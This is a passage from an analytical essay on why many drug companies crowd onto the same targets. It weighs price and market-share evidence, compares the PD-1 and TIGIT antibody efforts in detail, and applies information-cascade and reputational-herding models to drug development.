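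Sales give a different ranking. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers 492 launches in 131 classes between 1986 and 2012, and compares the drugs' market shares ten years after the first launch in each class. First entrants had about six percentage points more than an equal share, but later entrants led in more than half of the classes. In a class of four drugs, one of the three later entrants would lead three-quarters of the time by chance alone, so this result is less encouraging for later entrants than McKinsey suggests.

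A head start of three years or more gave a fairly large advantage, but one of a year or less gave none. Large companies that arrived first gained more than ten points of market share, while smaller companies that arrived first ended up with less than an equal share. Having fewer sales staff doesn't make a small company's drug worse for patients, so market share is a poor guide to health benefit. McKinsey also left out drugs with annual sales of $100 million or less, which excludes many of the disappointing drugs.

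### Whether crowding lowers prices

A drug that adds nothing medically could still help by making the others cheaper. *Competition and price among brand-name drugs in the same class* (Sarpatwari, DiBello and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten American studies of this effect. None found that a new brand lowered the list prices of brands already on sale. Three multiple sclerosis drugs cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000 a year in the 1990s and about $60,000 by 2013, although several competitors had arrived by then. The prices of three older drugs for rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases rose by 144% between 2009 and 2016, while three rivals entered, compared with the 33% rise projected from the earlier trend.

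List prices can mislead because insurers negotiate confidential rebates, and nine of the ten studies did not adjust for them. The tenth, on the arthritis drugs, found the 144% rise after adjusting for rebates, though only with an average for the whole class. *Trends in Within-Class Changes in US Average Wholesale Prices for Brand-Name Medications* shows that the pattern continued from 2015 to 2020. In five classes of drugs for chronic conditions, competing brands raised their list prices almost in step, again before rebates.

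Competition seems to affect a new drug's launch price more. In one of the reviewed studies, a new drug's launch price relative to its class was 38% lower when the class had two brands instead of one, and a third brand lowered it by another 19%. DiMasi and Paquette cite 20 follow-on drugs launched between 1995 and 1999, of which 80% cost less than the most expensive drug in the class. The average discount was 26%. But such discounts can shrink. Drugs that the FDA thought offered little or no improvement started cheap, but their prices rose 30% over eight years.

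Competition has a weak effect on prices partly because American doctors choose the drug while someone else pays, and partly because the payer often cannot refuse. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover nearly every approved drug, and Medicare's drug plans must cover all cancer drugs. A tenth cancer drug on the same target therefore gives these payers little bargaining power. Competition can lower prices, as it did for the new hepatitis C drugs, but an investor who forecasts that a crowded class will lower prices needs to identify a buyer who can refuse a drug.

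Doctors may also not regard the drugs as interchangeable. Jena, Calfee and Mansley (2009) studied five major classes in which the original drug lost its patent and became much cheaper. Demand for the follow-on drugs continued on its previous trend. Jena and colleagues take this as evidence that follow-on drugs are distinct treatments. That supports the claim that they have medical value but weakens the claim that they hold down prices, because drugs that do not replace each other put little pressure on each other's prices.

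### What companies pass up

Whether a crowd is wasteful also depends on what its members would otherwise have done. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022) scored each new drug by the share of its chemical fragments also found in the most similar earlier drug. Simvastatin, for example, shares 82% of its fragments with lovastatin. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their fragments with an earlier one.

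Among drugs that entered development at the same time for the same disease, one that was a standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval. But its early patents were worth about 10% more, judging by their effect on the company's share price. Investors would have allowed for the higher risk of failure, so novel drugs look like the better investment on average.

Companies might still avoid novel drugs for fear of running short of cash after a failure. Krieger and colleagues tested this using the 2003 law that extended Medicare to prescription drugs. Companies gained most if their drugs for older people had many years of patent protection left. Those companies went on to develop more drugs, and nearly all the increase was in novel ones. The increase included drugs for children and young adults, so new demand from older patients doesn't fully explain it. Among listed companies,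 those with little cash responded strongly, while those with large reserves hardly responded.

This is good evidence that money worries push companies towards safe variations, but it is only partly relevant to crowded targets. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin differ chemically but act on the same enzyme, so a novel molecule can belong to a crowded class. Krieger and colleagues also found that the companies with extra money developed more drugs for new targets. But the researchers measured value to shareholders, who profit from sales taken from a rival just as they do from a new cure.

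### The investor's defence of crowds

Bruce Booth, the venture capitalist who writes LifeSciVC, accepts that most investors in a crowded drug class may lose money but argues that patients still gain. He compares drug crowding to ride-hailing, which about 150 companies tried worldwide. A few, such as Uber and Lyft, won, and most of the investors probably lost money, but passengers got a service they use all the time. Booth hopes crowding will likewise leave each disease with a handful of approved drugs, so that patients can choose between different benefits and risks, and insurers between different prices.

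Booth grants that the sorting works worse for drugs. A software company hears from its customers within days or weeks, and a crowded software market often shrinks to a few winners within five years. Trials rarely compare competing drugs directly before approval. Until then, investors compare early data and the profile each company hopes its drug will have, and their decisions determine which companies survive. When money is plentiful, Booth writes, more companies survive than probably should.

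The comparison with ride-hailing fits a crowd that produces at least one good drug. Passengers lost nothing when a ride-hailing company closed, but people who join a drug trial give their time and accept side effects, and some forgo another treatment. By 2016, no later patient had benefited from the trials on the 193 pairs with repeated failures and no success. Booth also writes "No crowd, no drugs", arguing that new companies cannot start without early investors. That shows that drugs need investors, but not that they need 200 programmes on one target.

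Booth has a stake in the question because venture capitalists start and fund many of the companies in these crowds. More than 600 biotech companies have joined American stock exchanges since 2012, and Booth accepts part of the blame for the duplication among them. Early investors can sell their shares before the results of the decisive trials come out, so they may profit even if the crowd's drugs never help patients.

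Besides the neglected diseases and overfilled trials, Booth concedes that long-term losses drive investors out of biotech and into other industries. This is the most damaging concession. If investors do leave, the failure of a crowded class harms patients as well as investors, because the money lost on it is no longer available for the next drug.

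## PD-1 and TIGIT: two crowds around one idea

Two cancer targets, PD-1 and TIGIT, allow a closer comparison than averages over thousands of projects, which mix different diseases, decades and theories. Both are receptors on immune cells, and Roche, Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca and others developed antibodies against both, often for the same cancers. Both efforts rested on the idea that tumours escape attack by switching on the immune system's brakes, and that a drug can release those brakes. PD-1 drugs became a standard treatment for many cancers, while no TIGIT drug had reached the market by November 2025.

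PD-1 sits on T cells, which kill infected and cancerous cells. When it binds a protein called PD-L1, the T cell becomes less active. This normally protects healthy tissue, but many tumours carry PD-L1 too. An antibody against either protein blocks this binding, so doctors usually group PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs as one class.

TIGIT works less directly. It sits on T cells and natural killer cells, another kind of immune cell, alongside an activating receptor called CD226. Both receptors bind the same protein on tumour cells, but according to *Navigating the gut–metabolite–immune axis*, TIGIT binds it 30 to 100 times more tightly and so keeps CD226 from binding. In theory, blocking TIGIT removes an inhibitory signal and also lets CD226 activate the immune cell.

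### What companies knew about PD-1

The first evidence came from a different brake, CTLA-4. In 2010 researchers reported a trial in 676 people with advanced melanoma. Those who received ipilimumab, an antibody against CTLA-4, lived a median of about 10 months, compared with 6.4 months for those who received only an experimental vaccine. The trial showed that releasing an immune brake could extend life, but not that releasing PD-1 would.

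Evidence on PD-1 itself followed in 2012, when Bristol Myers Squibb's antibody nivolumab substantially shrank tumours in 28% of patients with melanoma, 27% with kidney cancer and 18% with lung cancer. The study had no comparison group, but advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own, so the drug was almost certainly responsible. A separate antibody against PD-L1 produced responses in all three cancers, which made a fluke even less likely. So v was high before there were any phase 3 results.

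Japan approved nivolumab for melanoma in July 2014, and the FDA approved Merck's pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for melanoma in September and nivolumab in December. In a phase 3 melanoma trial reported that November, 73% of patients on nivolumab were alive after a year, compared with 42% on chemotherapy. The main uncertainty for later companies was which other cancers would respond, since nivolumab had shrunk no colorectal or prostate tumours in the 2012 study.

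### What later PD-1 teams added

Merck's pembrolizumab entered human trials about five years after Bristol Myers Squibb's nivolumab, and Merck overtook its rival partly by choosing patients better. Merck tested pembrolizumab only in patients with untreated lung cancer whose tumours had high levels of PD-L1, and the drug beat chemotherapy. Bristol Myers Squibb set a much lower threshold for PD-L1, and nivolumab failed to beat chemotherapy. Both results came out in 2016. The antibodies are similar, so the choice of patients probably explains much of the difference. If Bristol Myers Squibb had been the only company in the field, doctors might have concluded that PD-1 drugs do not work as a first treatment for lung cancer.

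In 2021 dostarlimab, now owned by GSK, became the seventh drug against PD-1 or PD-L1 to be approved in the US. Its most striking results are in a small group of rectal cancers with a fault in DNA repair. These tumours accumulate many mutations, which makes them easier for the immune system to recognise. The usual treatment is chemotherapy, radiation and surgery, which can leave patients infertile or dependent on a colostomy bag. In 2022 researchers in New York reported that the tumour had disappeared in all 12 patients who had completed six months of dostarlimab, and none of them had needed surgery. By 2025 the tumour had disappeared in all 49 patients who had completed the treatment.

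Pembrolizumab already worked in advanced tumours with the same fault, and it would probably have done as well here. The researchers discovered a new use for this class of drugs rather than a better molecule. Having several companies make these drugs may still have helped, because academics with an unusual proposal could ask more than one for support.

Ivonescimab, a new design from the Chinese company Akeso, is a single antibody that blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. Summit Therapeutics, an American company, holds the US rights. In a trial called HARMONi-2, Chinese hospitals gave 398 people with untreated advanced lung cancer either ivonescimab or pembrolizumab. The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) reports survival up to August 2026. Patients lived for a median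 of 30.8 months on ivonescimab and 22.6 months on pembrolizumab. The risk of death at any given time was 27% lower on ivonescimab (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). Treatment caused serious side effects in 30% of patients on ivonescimab and 22% on pembrolizumab.

Ivonescimab has also outperformed two other PD-1 or PD-L1 inhibitors, tislelizumab (CURE, *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026) and durvalumab (OncLive, *Ivonescimab Plus Chemotherapy Represents a New SOC in First-Line Biliary Tract Cancer*, 2026).

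| Ivonescimab compared with | Cancer | Median survival on ivonescimab | Median survival on the older drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab | Lung, PD-L1-positive | 30.8 months | 22.6 months |
| Tislelizumab, both with chemotherapy | Lung, squamous type | 27.9 months | 23.7 months |
| Durvalumab, both with chemotherapy | Bile duct and gallbladder | 14.9 months | 12.1 months |

HARMONi-2 took place only in China, and *WCLC '26* (Fidler and Gardner, 2026) reports that the reliability of Chinese trials was debated at the conference where its investigators presented these results. A global trial, HARMONi-3, has since addressed part of that concern. *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports on its 603 patients with squamous lung cancer, all of whom also received chemotherapy. Median progression-free survival (the time until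 the cancer grew or the patient died) was 10.4 months on ivonescimab and 6.4 on pembrolizumab. According to *Summit's Ivonescimab Tops Keytruda on PFS* (Babu, 2026), no drug had beaten pembrolizumab on this measure in a global study before. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) adds that the benefit was consistent in Asian and non-Asian countries, but that overall survival so far shows only a "favorable trend".

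The FDA has not yet approved ivonescimab. In November 2026 it rejected the drug for a different group, lung cancer patients who had already taken a drug against EGFR (The Cancer Letter, *FDA rejects ivonescimab regimen for patients with NSCLC*, 2026). It did so because the drug had not shown a clear survival benefit (Gardner, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, 2026).

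VEGF was itself a crowded target. LifeSciVC's *Cancer Drug Targets* (2012) counted 70 clinical cancer projects against it, more than for any other target, and compared companies to lemmings. Yet the most successful redesign of a PD-1 drug so far pairs PD-1 with VEGF, so a target with dozens of drugs can still be useful. Pairing PD-1 with a second target doesn't always help, though. In August 2026 AstraZeneca stopped a phase 3 trial of volrustomig, which blocks PD-1 and CTLA-4, because it was unlikely to extend survival compared with pembrolizumab (Gardner, *AstraZeneca scraps Phase 3 trial of new bispecific in lung cancer*, 2026). Companies are already crowding into PD-1/VEGF drugs like ivonescimab, and Bilodeau's *Pharma is betting big on PD-1/VEGF bispecifics* (2026) suggests that they may be putting too much into lung cancer and too little into liver cancer.

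The PD-1 crowd also paid for much duplication. In September 2018 the Cancer Research Institute, an American charity, counted about 2,250 active trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs, about 50% more than a year earlier. Lloyd's count for January 2026 includes 259 drugs against PD-1 alone. LifeSciVC's rough figures from 2012 were $5 million for a preclinical programme and $20 million for a clinical one, which would put the cost of those 259 drugs between $1.3 billion and $5.2 billion, before any large phase 3 trials. Doctors learned little from some of the trials. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, another Chinese PD-1 antibody. Its main trial had taken place in one country and compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. Adding pembrolizumab to chemotherapy had already been shown to extend survival, so patients needed to know whether sintilimab was any better.

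### What companies knew about TIGIT

Roche's researchers published the main case for targeting TIGIT in 2014. In mice, antibodies against TIGIT and PD-L1 together cleared tumours that either antibody alone mostly failed to clear. Roche then tested its TIGIT antibody, tiragolumab, in people. None of the first 24 patients who received it alone responded. The mouse work had suggested that the drug needed a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug alongside it, so this result was less discouraging than it sounds. But TIGIT still lacked the kind of evidence that had made PD-1 convincing in 2012. To learn whether tiragolumab had any effect, Roche had to compare patients taking it alongside a second, effective drug with patients taking the second drug without it.

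The phase 2 trial of 135 patients made that comparison, and its response rates of 31% with tiragolumab and 16% without it set off the rush. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. After longer follow-up the rates were 37% and 21%, and progression was also slower with tiragolumab. The whole advantage in response rates came from the 58 patients with high levels of PD-L1, among whom the rates were 66% and 24%. Among the other 77, they were 16% and 18%. Tiragolumab might have worked only in patients with high PD-L1, but small trials often produce differences between subgroups that later trials don't reproduce.

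| | PD-1 at the end of 2014 | TIGIT at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the drug alone | 18–28% in three cancers | None in Roche's first 24 patients |
| Best randomised evidence | Longer survival in phase 3 | More responses and slower progression in a phase 2 trial |
| Approved drugs | 2 | 0 |

*Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer*, a review from September 2021, counted 15 companies with TIGIT antibodies in clinical development and five antibodies in phase 2 or later. It described the clinical data so far as enough to "assure safety and efficacy", although nobody had completed a phase 3 trial.

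Companies were also still making deals for TIGIT antibodies. BioWorld reported on 21 December 2021 that Novartis had taken a $1 billion option on ociperlimab, a TIGIT antibody from the Chinese company BeiGene. Novartis's upfront payment was $300 million, and the rest depended on later decisions and results. Three weeks later, BioWorld reported that the American company Coherus was taking up rights to another TIGIT antibody, from Junshi.

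### The failures and the exits

In spring 2022, Roche announced that tiragolumab had not significantly delayed progression in two phase 3 trials, first in small-cell lung cancer and then in the more common form of lung cancer that the phase 2 trial had studied. The second trial, SKYSCRAPER-01, mattered more because it enrolled patients with high PD-L1, the group that had seemed to benefit. The drug had a small effect in that trial. *TIGIT in cancer* gives a median time to progression of 7.0 months with tiragolumab and 5.6 without it, a difference that missed the trial's threshold for significance.

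Roche kept the trial going to see whether patients lived longer. In the final analysis, which it reported in November 2024, median survival was 23.1 months with tiragolumab and 16.9 without it. Medians can mislead in a trial of this size, even when they differ by six months. Over the whole follow-up, the risk of death was 13% lower with tiragolumab, with a plausible range from 29% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore gave no good evidence of a survival benefit, but it did not rule out a modest one.

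Other results were worse. In July 2024 Roche halted a trial in which patients were dying sooner on tiragolumab, atezolizumab (Roche's PD-L1 drug) and chemotherapy than on pembrolizumab and chemotherapy. Because the two groups took different drugs of the PD-1 class, tiragolumab may not explain the whole difference. Oncology Pipeline's *ESMO 2025* (2025) describes four more failures. In one, a liver cancer trial, the median time to progression was 8.3 months with tiragolumab and 8.2 without it. In another, patients whose oesophageal cancer had not progressed after chemotherapy and radiation did slightly worse on tiragolumab and atezolizumab than on atezolizumab alone.

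Roche did have one success, in a different oesophageal cancer trial. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* suggests that TIGIT may matter more in some tumours than in others. But the treatment group received tiragolumab together with a PD-L1 drug and chemotherapy, while the control group received only chemotherapy. Drugs of the PD-1 class already help in this disease, so the PD-L1 drug could account for the whole benefit.

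Rivals left at very different times:

| Company | TIGIT drug | When it left or stepped back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol Myers Squibb | BMS-986207 | February 2023 | Disappointing data |
| Novartis | Option on ociperlimab | July 2023 | Weak results across the class |
| Merck | Vibostolimab | December 2024 | Several phase 3 failures |
| BeiGene | Ociperlimab | April 2025 | An interim analysis found a survival benefit unlikely |
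| GSK and iTeos | Belrestotug | May 2025 | Too little effect on progression |
| Roche | Tiragolumab | July 2025 | Failure in liver cancer |
| Arcus | Domvanalimab | December 2025 | Failure in stomach and oesophageal cancer |

Several different antibodies had failed, so a fault in tiragolumab was an unlikely explanation, but most of them had an active stem. An active stem can attract other immune cells, which then kill the cell the antibody has attached to. This may help when that cell suppresses the immune system, but it does harm when the cell is one of the T cells that attack the tumour, which also carry TIGIT. In 2021, *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer* concluded from early data that an active stem was important. Arcus and its partner Gilead took the opposite view and disabled the stem in domvanalimab.

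This was a useful variation because the earlier failures gave little evidence about whether it would work. It also failed, and in December 2025 Arcus stopped its main trial after an independent committee reviewed interim survival data (Oncology Pipeline, *AstraZeneca becomes TIGIT's last man standing*). Two lung cancer trials of domvanalimab continued, but the company shifted its focus to a different drug.

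### AstraZeneca's remaining bet

AstraZeneca's rilvegostomig is an antibody against both PD-1 and TIGIT, with a weakened stem. Oncology Pipeline's *Astra extends its big pivotal TIGIT plan* lists 11 phase 3 trials with more than 9,000 planned patients, compared with roughly 5,000 in Roche's programme. By August 2026 the enrolment figures for some trials had changed, but the total was about the same. The registry entries for *ARTEMIDE-Lung02* and *ARTEMIDE-Lung03* each listed 1,160 patients instead of about 880. The entry for *TROPION-Lung12* listed 25 instead of 660, which suggests that the company stopped recruiting for that trial early.

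The clinical evidence for rilvegostomig is still limited. In an early trial, 62% of patients responded, including unconfirmed responses, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Astra keeps pushing on with rilvegostomig*. But the trial had no comparison group, and a drug that blocks PD-1 should shrink many tumours whether or not blocking TIGIT helps.

The 11 phase 3 trials vary in how much they can reveal about TIGIT. Three compare rilvegostomig with treatments that include no PD-1 or PD-L1 drug, so success in those would resemble Roche's success in oesophageal cancer. The most informative trials replace pembrolizumab or a similar drug with rilvegostomig and keep everything else the same. The first main results are due in April 2028 at the earliest.

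Domvanalimab's failure weakens the argument that disabling the antibody's stem would make TIGIT drugs work, but doesn't settle the question. Arcus gave its TIGIT and PD-1 antibodies separately, whereas rilvegostomig blocks both targets with one molecule, and ivonescimab shows that a two-target molecule can do well. A cautious estimate gives rilvegostomig a small chance of beating pembrolizumab, and a smaller chance of doing so because it blocks TIGIT.

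### Was the TIGIT crowd a mistake?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it was. They searched two public trial registries and found 21 companies with 30 TIGIT drugs. These companies enrolled nearly 49,000 patients in 220 trials between May 2016 and September 2025, at an estimated cost of $3.1–3.6 billion. By November 2025 the companies had stopped developing eight of the drugs, whose trials had enrolled nearly 15,000 people. Zhang and colleagues argue that about 95% of cancer drugs fail in development, so herding exposes many patients to drugs that are unlikely to win approval and diverts money from a broader range of projects.

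Their definition of herding, five or more companies working on the same target, would also cover PD-1, the GLP-1 receptor and the statins, so it cannot distinguish wasteful crowding from useful crowding. Applied to PD-1 in 2014, it would have counted against the work that led to ivonescimab and to dostarlimab's use in rectal cancer.

The 95% failure rate also doesn't show waste by itself, because 30 drugs against 30 different targets would mostly fail too. But those failures would be largely independent. At a 5% success rate, 30 independent drugs would have about a 79% chance of producing at least one approval. For 30 drugs against TIGIT, that chance could be no higher than v, the probability that TIGIT was a good target. The point about a broader range of projects is therefore the more persuasive half of the argument.

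*The ballad of TIGIT*, an essay on the site Owl Posting, defends the companies. It argues that intelligent theory and years of laboratory work supported TIGIT, that the early clinical signal was real evidence, and that "absolutely nobody" predicted the failure. On this view, people in drug development can do everything right and still fail. One reader recalled in a reply that many people said "I told you so" in public after the first failures, while there was a lot of disbelief in private. Other readers asked how convincing the animal evidence had been.

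That question also mattered for IGF-1R, an earlier crowded target. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, by two of the same researchers and other colleagues, reports that half of the published animal data showed the drugs slowing tumour growth by less than 50%. Companies could have seen that weakness before they started large trials. TIGIT's mouse results were better, so the comparison favours the essay's argument.

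But companies could have known beforehand that failure was likely. By the FDA's rough figures, 70–75% of drugs that enter phase 3 fail there, and cancer drugs tend to do worse than average. A company in 2021 could have thought the science was strong and still given tiragolumab less than an even chance. The essay shows that TIGIT deserved a serious test, which is a much weaker claim than that 15 companies should have pursued it.

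The marginal-team formula gives a rough estimate of how many teams TIGIT deserved. Antibodies against cell-surface proteins are relatively easy to make, so q was probably high for both targets, say 0.6. Setting v at 0.45 for TIGIT after the phase 2 trial gives the first team a 27% chance of success, in line with the FDA's figures. Three teams would then be worth funding before the long shot in the earlier example, whose first team adds 0.02. If a second PD-1 would have been worth ten times as much as a success on the long shot, the number rises to six. For PD-1, with v at 0.95, the numbers are four and seven.

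These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that better evidence for PD-1 is only part of the difference between the two crowds. When most competent teams can make a working antibody, it takes only a few of them to produce a first drug, even for an excellent target. The later PD-1 teams were worthwhile because they found new patients to treat and new designs, which was possible only because PD-1 was the right target.

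### Before and after the first phase 3 result

The two sides can be tested by comparing how much companies committed before spring 2022, when they had one encouraging phase 2 trial, with how much they committed afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' totals cover the whole period, but other sources make it possible to split them partly by date.

| When | New commitments | Latest evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
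| Up to September 2021 | 15 companies in clinical development | One encouraging phase 2 trial |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | Deals by Novartis and Coherus | The same |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | Six phase 3 trials of rilvegostomig, with about 4,460 planned patients | Two phase 3 failures and, from July 2024, worse survival in a third trial |
| March to December 2025 | Five more, with about 4,590 planned patients | No significant survival gain in SKYSCRAPER-01, and most rivals leaving |

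Most companies had therefore entered before the first failure, and much of the money had been committed by then. Fierce Biotech's *To TIGIT or not to TIGIT?*, written in the week after SKYSCRAPER-01's first result, reported that large drug companies had bet $6 billion on the target. That sum is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' estimate, which covers only trial costs, and headline figures for such deals often include payments due only if a drug succeeds.

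The essay's defence is strongest for this early period, but it does not justify the scale of the trials. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* notes that most of the phase 3 trials began soon after the phase 2 result, and that companies selected patients by PD-L1 at most, and not by any TIGIT-specific marker. At one point Roche had 12 phase 2 and phase 3 trials under way. Tanja Obradovic, an adviser on cancer drug strategy, asked in 2025 whether Roche should have staggered them around interim results (OncoDaily, *Tanja Obradovic Highlights Rilvegostomig’s Unique MoA in AstraZeneca’s TIGIT Program*).

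SKYSCRAPER-01 took about two years to give its first result and more than four to settle whether tiragolumab improved survival. If the drug had worked, staggering the trials would have made patients with other cancers wait, and rivals could have reached them first. But Roche could have run two or three trials in the most promising cancers while it waited. Merck had even less reason to start a similar set of trials at the same time, since its antibody was similar enough to Roche's that Merck could learn much of what it needed from Roche's results.

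After spring 2022 the record is mixed. Bristol Myers Squibb and Novartis left within about 15 months, which is evidence against the idea that companies simply follow one another. Evaluate Vantage's *Astra tentatively takes TIGIT pivotal* (2023) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb left in the same week that AstraZeneca announced its move into phase 3. Others continued for a while. Clinical Trials Arena reported in early 2023 that domvanalimab had delayed progression in a mid-stage trial but that the data were underwhelming. Roche started its liver cancer trial after a surprisingly good result from another small, mid-stage study, the same kind of evidence that had misled it in lung cancer.

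AstraZeneca's first trials of rilvegostomig were defensible because, in December 2023, the survival results from SKYSCRAPER-01 were still to come and nobody had completed a phase 3 trial of an antibody with a disabled stem. The five trials from 2025 are harder to justify as a test of TIGIT, because six were already under way and the evidence had worsened. The last of the five, in biliary cancer, was due to start the month domvanalimab failed. *Full year Q4 2025 clinical trial appendix* (2026) lists it among AstraZeneca's pipeline movements the following February.

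Yet this late spending does not fit herding, since AstraZeneca was expanding while nearly everyone else was leaving. The company may also have a commercial reason to continue that has little to do with TIGIT. Five of the 11 trials include combinations of rilvegostomig with Datroway or Enhertu, two cancer drugs that AstraZeneca already sells with a partner. Owning a PD-1 antibody to pair with them could be worth a great deal even if the TIGIT half of rilvegostomig does nothing for patients.

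## How to tell shared evidence from copying

The 15 companies with TIGIT antibodies in trials by late 2021 may each have judged the evidence for themselves, or some may have entered because others had. The difference matters when the number of companies pursuing a target is treated as evidence that the target is good. Fifteen independent judgements in a target's favour are strong evidence, but if fourteen companies only copied the first, their decisions add no evidence to the first company's judgement.

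### How three companies can start a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of rational copying. In a version for drugs, a target starts out equally likely to be right or wrong, and a company should enter only if it thinks the target is more likely right than wrong. Companies decide in turn. Each has private evidence, such as laboratory results, which points to the truth with probability p. It sees earlier companies' decisions but not their evidence.

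The first company follows its own evidence, so the second can infer that evidence from the first company's choice. If the second company's evidence agrees, it makes the same choice. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second company tosses a coin.

Suppose both companies enter. The third company knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did too. If p is 0.7 and the third company's own evidence is unfavourable, it should still put the chance that the target is right at 57%, so it enters. It would also have entered with favourable evidence, so the fourth company learns nothing from its choice. The fourth is then in the same position as the third and enters too, as does every company after it, in what is called an information cascade. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two companies split,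 their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

Even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that a cascade has begun after ten companies have decided is above 99.9%. Its direction can depend on the order in which companies decide. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of four investors, two with good news and two with bad. All four invest if the two with good news decide first, and none invest if those two decide last.

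The chance of ending in the wrong cascade follows from taking the companies in pairs. Both members of a pair choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, because the first must have misleading evidence and the second must either have misleading evidence too or lose the coin toss. They split with probability p(1 − p), and the next pair then starts again. Over a long line of companies, the chance of a wrong cascade is therefore:

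[(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] / (1 − p + p²)

| Accuracy of each company's evidence (p) | One company alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | The majority of 21 pooled pieces of evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |

A long line of companies that copy each other does only slightly better than one company alone, because most of their evidence never affects what anyone does. If 21 companies each had evidence with 70% accuracy and pooled it, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 25% when they copy each other in a cascade.

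Companies could avoid much of this loss if the early ones ignored each other's choices. If the first eleven followed their own evidence and the rest followed the majority of the eleven, the later companies would be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 25%. Bikhchandani and Sharma show that investors who cared about everyone's returns would behave somewhat like this. A company that cares only about its own return has no reason to, because ignoring useful information would hurt its own return and help only its successors.

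Cascades of refusal are harder to notice, because they leave good options unused. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. Drug developers could likewise pass over a sound target because others had.

A cascade is also easy to break, because the later companies rely on little more than the evidence of the first two, no matter how many have joined. A moderately informative public result can therefore change everyone's mind.

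### Copying to protect a reputation

The companies in a cascade are trying to make the right choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who instead copy to look competent. Neither the manager nor the employer knows how able the manager is, and the employer judges the manager by results.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is correct 80% of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. Two managers face the same decision, one after the other, and the employer assumes that each follows their own evidence. If both turn out to be wrong, the employer should put the chance that the second is able at 46%, since two able managers could have been misled by the same evidence. If only the second is wrong, the chance is 13%. A second manager whose evidence contradicts the first manager's choice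 therefore has a strong reason to ignore that evidence and copy the choice.

*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that, except in special cases, managers will copy in this way even when their mistakes are independent. Scharfstein and Stein had believed that such copying happens only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that paying managers based on their performance relative to peers gives them another reason to copy.

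A single early mover can be enough to start a reputational herd, whereas a cascade needs one option to be ahead by two choices. Reputational herding in drug companies is plausible but unconfirmed. A research director whose TIGIT programme failed alongside those of Roche and Merck would have had little need to justify the choice. Confirming that this motivated companies would take internal evidence of what their managers believed at the time.

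### Where the cascade model fits drugs badly

Drug companies see much of each other's data as well as each other's choices. Roche presented the results of its phase 2 TIGIT trial in public, so its rivals did not have to guess what Roche knew. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also consider the case where later companies can see earlier evidence. Each company's evidence then informs later decisions, even if that company followed the crowd. Enough contrary evidence will change the crowd's choice, and in the long run the crowd settles on the right one.

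The drug industry lies between these two cases. Companies usually disclose the main results of large trials but often don't disclose laboratory work on abandoned projects. Sankyo, for example, gave outsiders no data on compactin's safety in dogs, so Merck had to interpret Sankyo's decision to stop without it.

The model also assumes that an entrant's reward does not depend on how many others have entered. In a real market, each new company lowers the sales the next can expect, which discourages copying. Stock prices have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which every purchase raises the price just enough that an investor with unfavourable private information will not buy, so no cascade starts. Falling market share discourages copying less reliably, because nothing makes it fall by the right amount, and a market as large as the one for obesity drugs can look attractive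 even after dozens of companies have entered.

More seriously, companies can all be wrong without copying one another. Suppose 21 companies base their decisions on one public trial that has a 70% chance of pointing to the truth. The chance that they are all wrong is then 30%, which is worse than the 25% for a cascade. Each company has responded sensibly to the best evidence available. If they ignored their rivals, they would still make the same decisions, but a second, independent trial could help a great deal. The TIGIT rush may have happened largely this way, since the companies had all read Roche's result.

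Copying can even help people who already have all the data. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested this with groups of eight people, who had to guess whether an urn held six red balls and four green or four red and six green. In each of 20 rounds, every participant guessed and then saw a ball drawn from the urn. Some groups saw all their members' draws, while others also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, but the people who saw them guessed correctly about 5% more often.

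Seeing other people's guesses helped participants by correcting their mistakes in reading the data. When the numbers of red and green balls were close, participants chose the leading colour 79% of the time if they could see the guesses and 73% of the time if they couldn't. When one colour was well ahead, they mostly ignored each other's guesses. A company that is unsure how to read an ambiguous trial may also benefit from seeing how experienced rivals have read it. But the participants received eight new draws in every round, which gave them many chances to discover a mistake. Companies that entered after the TIGIT trial had to wait until 2022 for the first phase 3 results.

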